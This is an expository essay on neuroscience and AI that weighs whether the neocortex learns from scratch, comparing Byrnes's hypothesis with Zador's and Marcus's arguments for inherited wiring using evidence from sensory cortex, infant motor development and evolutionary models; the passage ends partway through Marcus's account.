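# Can the Neocortex Guide the Design of AGI? Learning, Innate Wiring and the Evidence from Sensory Cortex

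## The neocortex, and the places where inherited information can sit

The neocortex, or cortex for short, is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. People depend on it for seeing, speaking, planning and most other thinking, and they learn much of this after birth. Some AI researchers therefore treat the cortex as an example of a general learning machine and a possible guide to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. Researchers disagree about how much of the cortex they would have to copy. If it is a general learning machine, engineers may need only its method of learning, or they may also need the information that evolution built into its connections before any learning took place.

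Steven Byrnes, in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, argues that the cortex learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless to the animal until it has learned during the animal's lifetime. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behavior comes from the genome, and that animals learn quickly because they start life with highly structured brain connections. They disagree partly about brains and partly about words, since "wiring", "learning" and "innate" each have several meanings, and a claim can be true under one meaning but false under another.

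### The cortex and what lies beneath it

*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) reports that the average thickness of the neocortex ranges only from about 0.4 to 2.8 millimetres across species, so large-brained mammals gained cortex mainly by adding surface area, which then had to fold. The human neocortex makes up 75 to 84% of the brain by mass or volume and contains 12 to 16 billion neurons.

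Anatomists usually count six layers in the neocortical sheet, which differ in the size, shape and density of their cells. They also divide its surface into areas with different functions. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Other areas handle touch, hearing and movement, and still others combine the results. Mahon reports that small-brained mammals have perhaps 10 to 15 areas and that humans may have close to 200.

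Signals from the eyes, ears and skin reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. In a sensory area, most fibres from the thalamus end in layer 4. Cells there pass the signal up to layers 2 and 3, which send it to other cortical areas and down to layers 5 and 6. These deep layers carry the cortex's main output to the thalamus, the brainstem and the spinal cord. This textbook route leaves out most of the connections. In the cat's V1, for example, the thalamus supplies only about 6% of the synaptic contacts in layer 4, and most of the excitatory connections onto that layer's main cells come from other cortical neurons.

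Roughly the same route appears in many areas and many species, which is one reason people suspect that they share a single design. But there are differences between areas. *Layer 4 of mouse neocortex differs in cell types and circuit organization* used recordings from adult mice to show that nearly all the excitatory cells in layer 4 of V1 are pyramidal cells, with one long branch pointing toward the surface, while most of those in the touch area are star-shaped. Some of the inhibitory cells also differ, and they connect differently to their neighbours. An engineer who wanted to copy the cortical circuit would have to decide which of these differences matter.

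The brainstem and the hypothalamus are older structures below the cortex. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing and many reflexes. Its roof, the tectum, does much of the visual work in fish, amphibians and reptiles, such as turning toward a target or escaping from a threat. *A Critical Look at Critical Periods* (Gorzek and Trachtenberg, 2025) describes the hypothalamus, a small region under the thalamus, as largely setting the bodily state that an animal's behavior serves to maintain. Byrnes puts both structures in what he calls the Steering Subsystem, the part of the brain that on his account does not learn from scratch. A colt that walks within hours of birth has certainly inherited some information, but that information could be in the brainstem and spinal cord, in which case it would tell us little about the cortex.

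### Synapses and weights

A neuron collects signals on its branches and, if they push it past a threshold, fires a brief electrical pulse down a fibre to other neurons. The junction where one neuron affects another is a synapse. Synapses differ in strength and either excite or inhibit the receiving cell. Mahon cites an average of about 4,850 synapses per neuron in one region of the human temporal lobe, and an estimate of around 20,000 for a single large cell in the upper layers.

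Artificial neural networks borrow the scheme and strip it down. A unit receives numbers x₁ to xₙ from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the sum through some simple nonlinear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weight w₁ corresponds to the strength of one synapse. *Superposition mechanism as a neural basis for understanding others* explains that a deep network's weights are usually random at the start of training, so the network computes nothing useful, and that learning adjusts them until it does.

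Artificial weights correspond only loosely to synapses. A weight can change sign during training, whereas cortical neurons are either excitatory or inhibitory. Weights are also exact numbers, while synapses are noisy, which is one reason Zador suspects that inheritance does not fix synaptic strengths very precisely. He thinks that in a large brain where most pairs of neurons are unconnected, most of the information lies in which connections exist.

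### Architecture, learning rule and initialization

Evolution could have put information about the world into three parts of such a system. The architecture is the plan of which parts connect to which, apart from the strengths of the connections. The learning rule is the rule by which activity changes weights. The initialization is the set of values the weights have before learning begins. A standard learning step in an artificial network shows where each one enters:

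new weight = old weight − α × (slope of the error with respect to that weight)

The architecture determines which weights can change. The initialization supplies the "old weight" for the first step. The rest of the line is the learning rule, including the learning rate α, which sets how far the weight moves.

Machine-learning researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever makes a learner find some patterns more easily than others. It can lie in any of the three places, and every learner has some. In support, Zador cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, by which any learning method does badly on some distribution of data. The cortex must therefore have some inductive bias, and the useful question is where that bias sits and how specific it is.

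In the brain, the long-distance routes are the clearest case of inherited architecture. Chemical gradients in the embryo lay out the axes of the cortex and help guide fibres from the thalamus to their targets. Gorzek and Trachtenberg conclude that cortical learning, although plastic, takes place within a highly constrained architecture. Inheritance could also shape the learning rule differently in each region. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) propose that the brain optimizes cost functions (measures of error or failure that learning tends to reduce), and that these functions differ between brain regions and change over development. A cost function determines the direction in which learning changes the weights, so it belongs with the learning rule here, though it could fairly be counted as a fourth place for inherited information.

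Architecture and initialization are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, because a missing connection behaves just like one with its weight fixed at zero. Zador deliberately uses "wiring" to cover both which neurons connect and how strongly. Readers who think he means only starting strengths will think he claims more than he does.

### A worked example: two ways to read a small image

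A black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 1,024 numbers, which a network's first layer might turn into 1,024 new numbers.

In a fully connected layer, every output has its own weight for every pixel, which here makes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. Nothing in the layer marks two pixels as neighbours. The layer would learn just as well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way before training, because its random starting weights contain no information about pixel order.

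A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the image. The filter covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels and has nine weights. At each position the layer multiplies the nine pixels by the nine weights and adds up the results, and if the image has a border of zeros around it there are 1,024 positions and therefore 1,024 outputs, as before. Nine weights now do the job of a million. (A real network would use several filters, each with its own nine.)

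The convolutional layer is a special case of the fully connected one. Fixing at zero every weight that joins an output to a pixel outside its patch reduces the million connections to 8,836, and the remaining weights are then forced to share nine values. Both restrictions are built into the architecture. The first reflects an assumption that nearby pixels are related, and the second that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting in every other part. Photographs mostly satisfy these assumptions, but scrambled photographs do not, so the convolutional layer loses its advantage on them.

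Both layers can start from random weights, and neither can recognize anything before training. But the convolutional layer has inherited information about the visual world that the fully connected layer has to learn from data. A designer could add more inherited information through the initialization, by setting the filter's left column to −1, its middle column to 0 and its right column to +1, so that it responds to vertical edges before training. Or the designer could add it through the learning rule, by leaving the filter random and raising its learning rate so that it settles sooner than the rest of the network.

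The cortex cannot reuse one synapse in many places, so it cannot literally be a convolutional network. If distant patches of V1 end up with similar detectors, either development built them that way or the patches learned them from similar input.

### How much starting weights can carry

*Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether inherited knowledge naturally belongs in the architecture, as the example may suggest. It uses meta-learning to give different architectures an artificial form of inheritance. An inner loop learns a single task from a few examples. An outer loop runs over many tasks and adjusts the starting weights until the inner loop does well on new ones.

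In one experiment, the networks had to learn concepts such as "red and not striped" from pictures of simple objects. With random starting weights, five labelled examples and 200 learning steps, a fully connected network reached 63.5% accuracy and a convolutional network 71.7%. With meta-learned starting weights and a single step, they reached 82.3% and 84.2%. The gap between the two networks shrank from about eight percentage points to two, and other architectures scored in the same range.

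This is good evidence that starting weights can produce results that people usually credit to architecture. It is weaker evidence about starting weights alone, because the outer loop also tuned a separate learning rate for every weight, which is part of the learning rule. The test concepts also came from the same source as the training concepts, and all the architectures failed badly on tasks very unlike those used in the outer loop.

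Inherited weights can also be hard to detect. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes simulations that alternated an evolutionary step with ordinary learning. The evolved networks learned about ten times as fast as usual but performed no better before training, so testing their performance at "birth" would not have revealed what they had inherited. On Byrnes's definition, such a network still learns from scratch, because its outputs are useless until it has learned, even though evolution has shaped its weights. His claim that the cortex learns from scratch and the claim that evolution tunes its starting weights can therefore both be true. It is unclear whether real evolution could do this, because the simulations adjusted the weights directly, while evolution in animals has to work through a genome far too small to list every connection.

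### Three meanings of "innate"

People call a feature of the brain innate when genes specify it, when it is present at birth, or when it is present before any sensory experience. Zador uses two of these senses in one paper, describing innate processes as "encoded in the genome" and, later, innate behavior as "already present at birth". The senses often coincide, but not always. Adult teeth develop without experience, yet no newborn has them, and an animal that can hear in the womb could be born knowing a sound it learned there. Rodents are born two weeks before they can see, because their eyelids are still shut.

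Retinal waves fall into that gap. Before vision begins, cells in the retina fire without outside stimulation, and the firing spreads between neighbouring cells as a slow wave. In mice, the waves begin before birth and continue past the tenth day after birth, according to *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves*. *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* reports that they can travel through the thalamus to V1 while the eyes are still closed.

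Suppose a wave of spontaneous activity in a mouse's retina strengthens a synapse in V1 on the fifth day after birth, before the animal has seen anything. Genes built the retina, but no gene specifies that synapse. Gorzek and Trachtenberg count the waves among the "innate mechanisms" that lay out V1's map of the visual field. Behpour, Field and Albert (2021), in *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern*, call the process "innate learning" because one learning rule could run on spontaneous activity before the eyes open and on images afterwards. Zador notes that neuroscientists usually reserve the word "learning" for the effects of experience, which would exclude this case.

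Two narrower terms avoid most of the trouble. Inherited structure traces to the genome's instructions. Structure present before experience is whatever exists before input from the world arrives, whether genes or the nervous system's own activity produced it. The distinction matters to engineers because reproducing a connection that genes specify requires copying the specification, while copying the learning rule and feeding it artificial waves might be enough to reproduce one that retinal waves created.

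## The case that the cortex learns from scratch

In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all parts of the neocortex share a common algorithm, an idea now called cortical uniformity. It attracts people who want to build AGI, because an engineer who worked out how one patch of cortex learns would understand most of the rest. Jeff Hawkins has promoted it for years, and in 2015 Jacob Cannell described the brain as a "universal learning machine". The idea allows for differences between areas. In the comments on *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes quotes Hawkins as saying that Mountcastle knew about these variations, and that the issue is how much the areas have in common.

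Byrnes published his own argument in 2022 and last revised it in January 2026. He also believes in uniformity, but his main hypothesis is that the cortex learns from scratch, meaning that before it has learned anything, its signals help the animal no more often than chance. He compares the cortex to a blank flash drive and to the hippocampus, a brain structure that stores memories. The ability to recall memories helps an animal only once it has some to recall. Byrnes thinks of the whole cortex as a very elaborate memory of this kind.

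### What the hypothesis leaves to the genes

Byrnes's view is far from the "blank slate", because in his account genes supply the rules for changing connections, the rules for computing outputs, the large-scale wiring plan, and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which can differ between areas and change with age). He would still call it learning from scratch if 50,000 patches of cortex each used a wildly different learning algorithm, though he doubts that the cortex is like that.

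He also denies that the hypothesis makes nurture more important than nature. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which he excludes from it, can do a great deal. In mice, for example, one brainstem circuit detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. Learning can also serve an inherited goal. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but has no instructions for producing one. The bird tries out sounds until it produces a song that its brainstem recognizes as good. Most people would reasonably call that song innate, even though the bird had to learn it.

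Byrnes distinguishes learning from scratch from plasticity in general, since almost any part of the brain can change. When a rat wins a fight, a connection in its hypothalamus gets stronger, and a rat with many wins becomes more aggressive. Byrnes regards this as a counter, with perhaps a single adjustable number, whereas a learning-from-scratch algorithm may adjust millions of numbers and would probably work better with more. He admits that there could be cases in between, but says that every real example he has met is clearly one kind or the other. A cortical circuit that did something useful before the animal had learned to do it would refute his claim, but plasticity in the brainstem would not.

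According to Byrnes, the parts of the brain that learn from scratch are the cortex (including the hippocampus and part of the amygdala), the striatum beneath it, and the cerebellum at the back. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain by volume and the cerebellum about 10%. He puts the total at over 90%. The rest is the hypothalamus, the brainstem and a few small structures. His original figure was 96%, but in 2024 he removed the thalamus and the pallidum, a structure next to the striatum, from the list because parts of them seemed to have other functions. He expects a few more small exceptions.

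He offers four lines of evidence, and they differ a good deal in strength.

### How much the whole picture explains

Most of Byrnes's confidence in the hypothesis comes from using it. For years he has tried to explain as many facts about brains and behavior as he could, assuming that the cortex learns from scratch and that its areas run similar algorithms. These assumptions rule out many possible explanations, so he would expect to have got stuck quickly if they were wrong. Instead, he reports that he keeps finding explanations he considers elegant.

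This is weak evidence for anyone else because Byrnes chose the facts, proposed the explanations and judged how good they were. His assumptions also constrain him less than he suggests. If a newborn animal does something clever, he can attribute it to the brainstem or to learning in the womb. If two cortical areas work differently, he can attribute the difference to their inputs or their hyperparameters. Any of these explanations may be right, but with so many available he was unlikely to find a fact he couldn't explain. In a related complaint, a commenter on the post wrote that someone who argues from abstract computation should propose a system, demonstrate that it can do what a mind does, and then find its components in the brain, but Byrnes had skipped the demonstration.

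An essay in the magazine Asterisk endorses the idea of a two-part brain while calling the theory "far from validated in its details". It draws on findings from several other laboratories, including a 2023 finding by Fei Chen and colleagues that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this pattern if evolution had put its special-purpose machinery in those regions and a general learner in the cortex. But the number of cell types is a poor measure of how much inherited information a region holds, because a few types could still connect in very specific ways.

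### Which parts of the brain run newborn behavior

The hypothesis makes a clearer prediction about newborns. If an animal does something useful at birth that it did not learn in the womb, some part of the brain outside the cortex, striatum and cerebellum must control it.

In *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) argue that the cortex does not control movement at birth in any mammal, including humans. Their best evidence comes from the primary motor cortex, or M1, which drives many voluntary movements in adults. Passing a small current into an adult rat's M1 moves a limb. In infant rats it has no effect until about 25 days after birth, when it produces simple movements such as extending the wrist. Grasping appears around day 30, and the range of movements keeps growing until day 60. Yet fibres from M1 reach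 the spinal cord within a few days of birth, so for about three weeks the connection exists but stimulating M1 produces no movement.

Kittens show a similar delay. Before day 60, electrical current produces movement at only 5% of the M1 sites tested. By days 81 to 90, it does so at about 67%, as in adults. The brainstem can produce movement much sooner. In two-day-old kittens, stimulating the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the brainstem's roof, moves the eyes, limbs, neck, ears and whiskers.

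Nobody can run such experiments on human infants, so Blumberg and Adolph rely on indirect evidence. A stroke in the motor cortex often paralyses an adult at once, whereas a similar stroke around birth causes no detectable motor disability at first, and the effects usually appear only after six months or more. This shows that newborns can move without the damaged cortex, but not quite that the cortex was doing nothing, since other parts of the brain may have compensated for its loss. Blumberg and Adolph also use a model of 271 events in brain development across 18 mammals, which occur in much the same order in each species. From this evidence they estimate that cortical control begins in humans at three to six months.

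Psychologists who study infants objected, because much of what they believe about infant minds comes from where babies look. Aslin, Fox and colleagues, in *Multiple pathways to developmental continuity in infant cognition*, point out that Blumberg and Adolph have no direct evidence that the human infant's cortex is cut off from eye movements. They also list cases in which behavior matches electrical signals from the cortex. For instance, newborns prefer to look at faces, and their brain signals distinguish faces too. Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, add that adults also use structures below the cortex when they think, so a behavior that depends on those structures may still involve cognition. They suggest that the cortex influences behavior weakly from the start and more strongly over the first year. They concede that both their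 account and the one they criticize go well beyond the data.

In their answer, *Infant action and cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) add evidence from macaques, whose M1 also begins to drive movement late, and say that the human M1 is unlikely to do so before six months. Their two articles disagree about what magnetic stimulation of M1 does in newborn babies. The earlier one says that it elicits movements, and the later one says that it triggers activity in the arm muscles without producing movement.

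Those who argue that the cortex learns from scratch have the stronger argument about brain signals that coincide with infant movements. In infant rats, M1 neurons fire after a limb has moved, because they are receiving sensation from it. A brain scanner is too slow to show this order, and a researcher who saw only the scan would probably conclude that M1 had caused the movement. *Maturation of Sensori-Motor Functional Responses in the Preterm Brain* reports that wrist movements in preterm babies coincide with activity in a small region of sensorimotor cortex, but for the same reason its method cannot establish whether that activity produces the movement.

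So the case is strong for limbs and weaker for eyes. Blumberg and Adolph acknowledge that they found no study in any species that stimulated the infant cortex to test its control of eye movements. But an early cortical influence on the eyes, of the sort that Liu and colleagues propose, would count against Byrnes only if it helped the baby before the cortex had learned anything. Liu and colleagues suggest that signals from below the cortex dominate at first and drive its learning.

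### Animals without a cortex, and babies who stick out their tongues

Cats whose entire cortex was surgically removed soon after birth grew up able to eat, drink and groom themselves. Females mated and cared for their young. The cats used sight and touch to find their way around, and two of them learned to choose between visual patterns in a maze. This learning fits Byrnes's scheme if it happened in the striatum or the cerebellum. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that rats with nearly all of the neocortex removed also feed, swim, fight and mate, though often at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

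These experiments show that the brain below the cortex can produce a large repertoire of behavior, but not that it does so alone in an intact newborn. They may also be a poor guide to humans. *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* stresses that adult humans lose far more than rats do when they lose cortex. The closest human case is hydranencephaly, a rare disorder in which fluid-filled sacs replace the cerebral hemispheres. According to Scientific American's *Does Self-Awareness Require a Complex Brain?*, many children with the disorder appear relatively normal at birth but then often develop seizures, impaired vision and growth problems. We would expect this course if the cortex matters little at birth and a great deal later.

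Some experiments seem to show newborns doing things that require a cortex. In the best-known example, a newborn sticks out its tongue after an adult does. To imitate a face, a baby would have to turn what it sees into movement of a body part it cannot see. Only some laboratories find the effect. Byrnes describes a rival explanation, that babies stick out their tongues at anything that interests them, including flashing lights and bursts of music. Blumberg and Adolph add that babies also do this spontaneously, most often at birth and less and less over the next three months. Imitating through the cortex would also require long connections out of V1 that newborns lack. If newborns do imitate, they probably do it with the brainstem.

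An experiment from the 1980s shows how easily researchers can attribute a behavior to the wrong part of the brain. Newborns looked at bars tilted at 45 degrees until they lost interest, then looked longer when the bars changed to 135 degrees. The experimenters took this as proof of a working visual cortex because they believed only the cortex had neurons that respond most strongly to edges at one angle. Blumberg and Adolph point out that researchers have since found such neurons in the superior colliculus and even the retina.

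Aslin and colleagues cite evidence that newborns recognize their mother's voice, which they can only have learned in the womb. Byrnes accepts that the learning algorithms he proposes may start running before birth, and calculates that a three-month-old has had four million waking seconds of experience. A young baby's useful ability therefore counts against his view only if the cortex produces it and the baby has had no chance to learn it. No experiment on human infants has yet established both conditions.

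### What a silent cortex may contain

All this evidence concerns when the cortex begins to affect behavior, not what the cortex contains. Suppose that a newborn's motor cortex already had its adult weights but no working route to the muscles. The baby would move just like a baby with random weights. Stimulating M1 would have just as little effect, and a stroke would cause just as little immediate harm. The cortex's outputs would be useless to the baby, as Byrnes predicts, but only because they couldn't reach the muscles.

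The rat's motor cortex (M1) already has structure during its silent period. Its neurons form a map of the body and respond to sensation from the matching limb well before the area can move that limb. The animal's own activity probably helps build the map. Blumberg and Adolph report that the brainstem of an eight-day-old rat produces hundreds of thousands of small twitches a day during sleep, and that each one sends feedback to M1. Glanz, Sokoloff and Blumberg (2023), in *Neural decoding reveals specialized kinematic tuning after an abrupt cortical transition*, found that M1's activity then quickly comes to carry more information about limb movement, and that its neurons come to differ more from one another in what they respond to.

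*More Than a Small Brain* suggests that the brain might keep M1 disconnected for so long because an unfinished motor area with access to the muscles could interfere with behavior that older structures already control. This explanation works equally well whether the cortex starts with random or partly correct weights. Only recordings from inside the cortex can distinguish these two possibilities.

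### The argument from uniformity

Byrnes makes a more direct argument from the uniformity of the cortex. The adult neocortex handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. If all its areas run roughly the same algorithm, something else must explain why they do different things. Learning would explain it, since engineers have trained the same type of network, the transformer, to produce text, images, music and commands for robots. Byrnes says he cannot make sense of a cortex that is uniform but does not learn from scratch.

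However, evolution could have given cortical areas the same learning algorithm but different starting weights. Two copies of a transformer with the same architecture and learning rule can behave quite differently from the moment they are switched on if an engineer has loaded different trained weights into each. Byrnes rejects this idea, which some researchers call "evolutionary pretraining", but uniformity alone does not rule it out. He would need a further reason to think that evolution could not supply the weights, such as the genome's small size or the random wiring he discusses next.

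The evidence for uniformity is also mixed. Byrnes concedes that areas differ in the thickness of their layers, the shapes of their cells and their long-distance connections, but he treats these differences as different settings of one algorithm. In support, he notes that the six-layered neocortex shades gradually into older, three-layered cortex. Nobody could turn one computer program into an unrelated one by small steps and keep it useful at every step, so he infers that both kinds of cortex run versions of the same program. However, the gradual change anatomists see is in the arrangement of cells, and nobody knows how closely the computation follows that arrangement.

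A commenter on the post called uniformity "extremely useful" but not literally accurate, citing differences in how the areas develop and in their thickness. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the same algorithm. Byrnes's practical version of the claim is that a researcher who fully understood one area of neocortex would be well on the way to understanding every other part of the cortex. That is a better claim to argue about, and experiments that rewire or transplant pieces of cortex test something like it.

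### Random mixing

Byrnes's last and most specific argument concerns pattern separation, in which a layer of many small neurons combines incoming signals in many different ways and passes the combinations on. This is the only one of his arguments that explains why evolution could not have set the weights even if doing so would have helped.

Take 20 input fibres, each of which is either on or off. Every cell in the mixing layer listens to three of them and fires only when all three are on. The number of different ways to choose three inputs from 20 is

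(20 × 19 × 18) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,140

so a layer with one cell for each combination turns 20 signals into 1,140.

Now suppose that two similar scenes each turn on 10 inputs and have 8 of them in common, so the raw signals overlap by 80%. Each scene activates 120 cells in the mixing layer, one for each way to choose three of its 10 inputs. The scenes share only 56 of these cells, one for each way to choose three of the 8 common inputs, so the overlap falls to 47%. This makes it easier for a later neuron to tell the scenes apart. Activity is also sparser, since each scene activates about a tenth of the cells in the layer, compared with half of the inputs.

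An engineer would usually train an extra layer instead of fixing it in advance, using backpropagation, which works backward from the final error to find how much each earlier weight contributed to it. Byrnes doubts that neurons can easily do this through several layers. A fixed mixing layer provides some of the benefit of an extra trained layer, and the brain then has to train only the connections after it.

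The argument depends on whether chance decides which cell receives which combination of inputs. Suppose an animal should flinch whenever inputs 3, 8 and 15 are on together. In one animal, cell 41 happens to receive those three inputs, while in its sister, cell 906 does. If the genome specified a strong connection from cell 41 to the flinching neuron, the first animal would flinch at the right time and the second would flinch at something irrelevant. In a randomly wired animal, cell 41 has a 1 in 1,140 chance of receiving the right three inputs. There is therefore no evolutionary benefit to fixing the weights after the mixing layer.

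The genome could instead specify a learning rule. Each time a signal from elsewhere in the brain indicates that flinching was correct, the rule strengthens the connections from whichever cells have just fired. The cell that receives inputs 3, 8 and 15 fires every time, while most of the others fire only sometimes, depending on what else is in the scene. After enough occasions, its connection is stronger than most of the others, whether the cell is number 41 or number 906. Until then the layer's output is useless to the animal, which is what Byrnes means by learning from scratch.

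The best evidence for random mixing comes from fruit flies. Their mushroom body, a learning center in the brain, has mixing cells whose connections differ even between genetically identical flies. Byrnes says he is less sure about vertebrates. He thinks random mixing is likely in the cerebellum, partly because its 50 billion granule cells seem too many for the genome to wire one by one. He also cites the hippocampus and small cells in layer 4 of the neocortex, though he says only "many (not all)" neocortical areas have these cells.

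The commenter accepted the argument for the cerebellum and the fly but doubted that layer 4 works this way. Sensory areas contain orderly maps, so neighbouring cells in layer 4 respond to similar things. A neuron in the layers above that takes random inputs from a small neighbourhood will therefore receive much the same signal whichever cells it connects to, and evolution could make use of that. In the toy example, cells 1 to 50 would all respond to similar combinations in every animal, so the genome could specify a strong connection from that group without distinguishing between its cells. The commenter added that the connections from layer 4 to the layers above are not random anyway, since they attach to particular parts of the receiving cells, although learning might have produced that order.

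The anatomy of layer 4 in V1 adds to the doubt. In the mouse, the layer's main cells are pyramidal cells, not granule cells like those of the cerebellum. In the cat, its main cells get most of their excitatory input from other cortical neurons, so the layer does not simply mix signals from outside. Neither fact rules out some random mixing, but Byrnes's argument is strongest for the cerebellum and weakest for the neocortex, the part that people hoping to copy human intelligence care about most.

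### From a simple algorithm to AGI

If the cortex does learn from scratch, engineers may be able to reproduce it without understanding an adult brain. They could try to copy the learning algorithm and let it learn the rest. Byrnes thinks this would be far easier, and draws a comparison with artificial neural networks. Researchers who examine the units of a trained image classifier find a vast number of detectors that combine in complicated ways. These detectors came from training rather than design, and the training procedure is short enough to write down. It uses the same learning step whether the network has nine weights or a million.

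Byrnes also gives a reason to expect the brain's algorithm to be simple. People invented quantum mechanics, though nothing in their ancestors' lives resembled it. An algorithm built on broad regularities, such as that patterns recur and that things consist of other things, might eventually discover such a theory. Byrnes cannot see how a complicated collection of special-purpose tricks could. He grants that the architecture may be intricate, but thinks researchers could copy much of it from published anatomy. They might not need all of it, since some infants recover fully from brain damage and some adults live independently without a cerebellum.

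Even if the cortex learns from scratch, it may not be feasible to reverse-engineer. Under Byrnes's definition, a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms still learns from scratch, and reverse-engineering it could be hopeless. The project would be feasible if the algorithms were few and simple. Byrnes says he does not rely on uniformity, but without something close to it he has only the argument from quantum mechanics, which is an intuition about what complicated algorithms cannot do. The argument also leaves open a middle possibility, that a general algorithm works at human speed only because evolution has given it a good start.

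The commenter suspected that this is true, because there is a lot to learn and little time to learn it, so a head start might be necessary, not just convenient. Byrnes had offered the convolutional network as an example of a system that learns from scratch without difficulty. The commenter answered that engineers adopted it because fully connected networks with random weights were poor at recognizing images. Byrnes replied that a convolutional network also starts with random weights, so it learns from scratch and has a head start at the same time. That answers the objection as a matter of definition. By the end of the exchange, the commenter agreed that a program that learns from scratch could probably end up working much like a brain, though it might take longer.

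Copying the learning algorithm would also not determine what the system should learn. The Asterisk essay argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but know much less about training signals, such as cost functions. In Byrnes's account, the brain's training signals come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, so an engineer who wanted a system with human abilities and motives would also have to study the inherited wiring there.

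## The case that evolution supplies much of the wiring

Byrnes credits evolution with the cortex's learning rules and large-scale layout, but Zador credits it with most of what animals do. He starts from how much training artificial networks need. One system for answering questions about pictures trained on more than ten million labelled examples. To get that many answers, a child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for almost four months. Children therefore can't learn to recognize things mainly from labels. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks, think children instead have a powerful way to learn from unlabelled experience.

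Zador doubts that even a clever learning algorithm could explain most animals' abilities, because most animals have much less time to learn than humans do. A squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Zador concludes that evolution supplied most of these abilities through the genome.

### Mice that dig the right burrow

One of his examples is burrowing in *Peromyscus*, a group of North American mice. *Behavioral genetics and genomics* (Hoekstra and Robinson, 2022) gives the details. In the laboratory, the oldfield mouse digs a burrow about 40 centimetres long, with a 20-centimetre entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that stops just below the surface. The closely related deer mouse digs an entrance tunnel of about 7 centimetres and no escape tunnel.

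Oldfield mice born in the laboratory dig the long burrow even if they have never touched soil or watched another mouse dig, and even if deer mice raised them. They start digging at 19 days old, five days before weaning, and their first burrows are smaller than an adult's but already have the same shape.

Hybrids of the two species dig like oldfield mice, and when they mate with deer mice, their offspring dig burrows that range in length from one species' typical burrow to the other's. *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation* suggests that the long burrow evolved through changes at only a few places in the genome, which separately affect the length of the entrance and the presence of an escape tunnel. Not every difference between wild mice is inherited. Island and mainland deer mice differ greatly in aggression, but Hoekstra and Robinson report that the difference disappears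 when their offspring grow up in the same laboratory.

This is strong evidence that the two species inherit different burrowing behavior, but weaker evidence that an oldfield mouse digs without having learned anything, since by day 19 it has had plenty of practice moving its limbs. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* also warns that "encoded in the genome" is a metaphor, because genes produce their usual result only in a normal environment.

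### Why selection favours an early start

Zador also gives an evolutionary reason to expect animals to be competent early in life. Suppose species X performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while species Y starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If adults of both species perform equally well, X will outcompete Y, because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter.

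Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a paper that Zador co-wrote, put the idea into a formula. Let c(t) be the share of situations that an animal handles correctly on day t, and let α be the daily risk of death for an animal that gets everything wrong. The probability p that the animal is still alive then changes from one day to the next as follows:

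p(t + 1) = p(t) × [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

Suppose α = 0.1. If a young X handles 98% of situations correctly throughout its first 30 days, it has about a 94% chance of surviving them. If a young Y improves steadily from 50% to 98% over the same period, its chance is about 45%. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which can't safely learn by trial and error because a fall could kill it.

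The conclusion assumes that the adults do equally well, and Zador accepts that often they won't. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows. When conditions change within a lifetime, a species that learns may do better, so he expects evolution to produce a mixture of innate and learned behavior.

Shuvaev and colleagues admit that their formula does not explain why mammals stay helpless for so long after birth. This exception is awkward for applying the formula to the neocortex, because only mammals have one, and humans stay immature longer than perhaps any other species. Early competence has obvious benefits, but other factors evidently sometimes outweigh them.

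### Evolution as an outer loop

Zador describes an animal's abilities as the product of two nested optimization loops. In the inner loop, an animal learns during its life by changing its synapses. In the outer loop, natural selection changes genomes over generations, with the number of offspring as the reward. The outer loop has run for hundreds of millions of years, over quadrillions of lives.

Training an artificial network from random weights has to do the work of both evolution and individual learning. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning". If he is right, people who compare a network's ten million examples with a child's few are leaving out most of the data behind the child's abilities, which came through evolution.

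Marcus objects to calling evolution a form of learning because the word would then cover everything that either side in the debate has ever believed in, and one could equally say that rock formations have learned their shapes. Zador himself notes an important difference between the two. Learning can change a synapse directly, while evolution can change only the genome, which then has to build the synapses. Evolution can therefore pass on only what the genome can encode, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck.

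### What the inherited part might contain

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, goes further than Zador in saying what evolution may have put into the mind. He treats cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats for representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be as small as possible.

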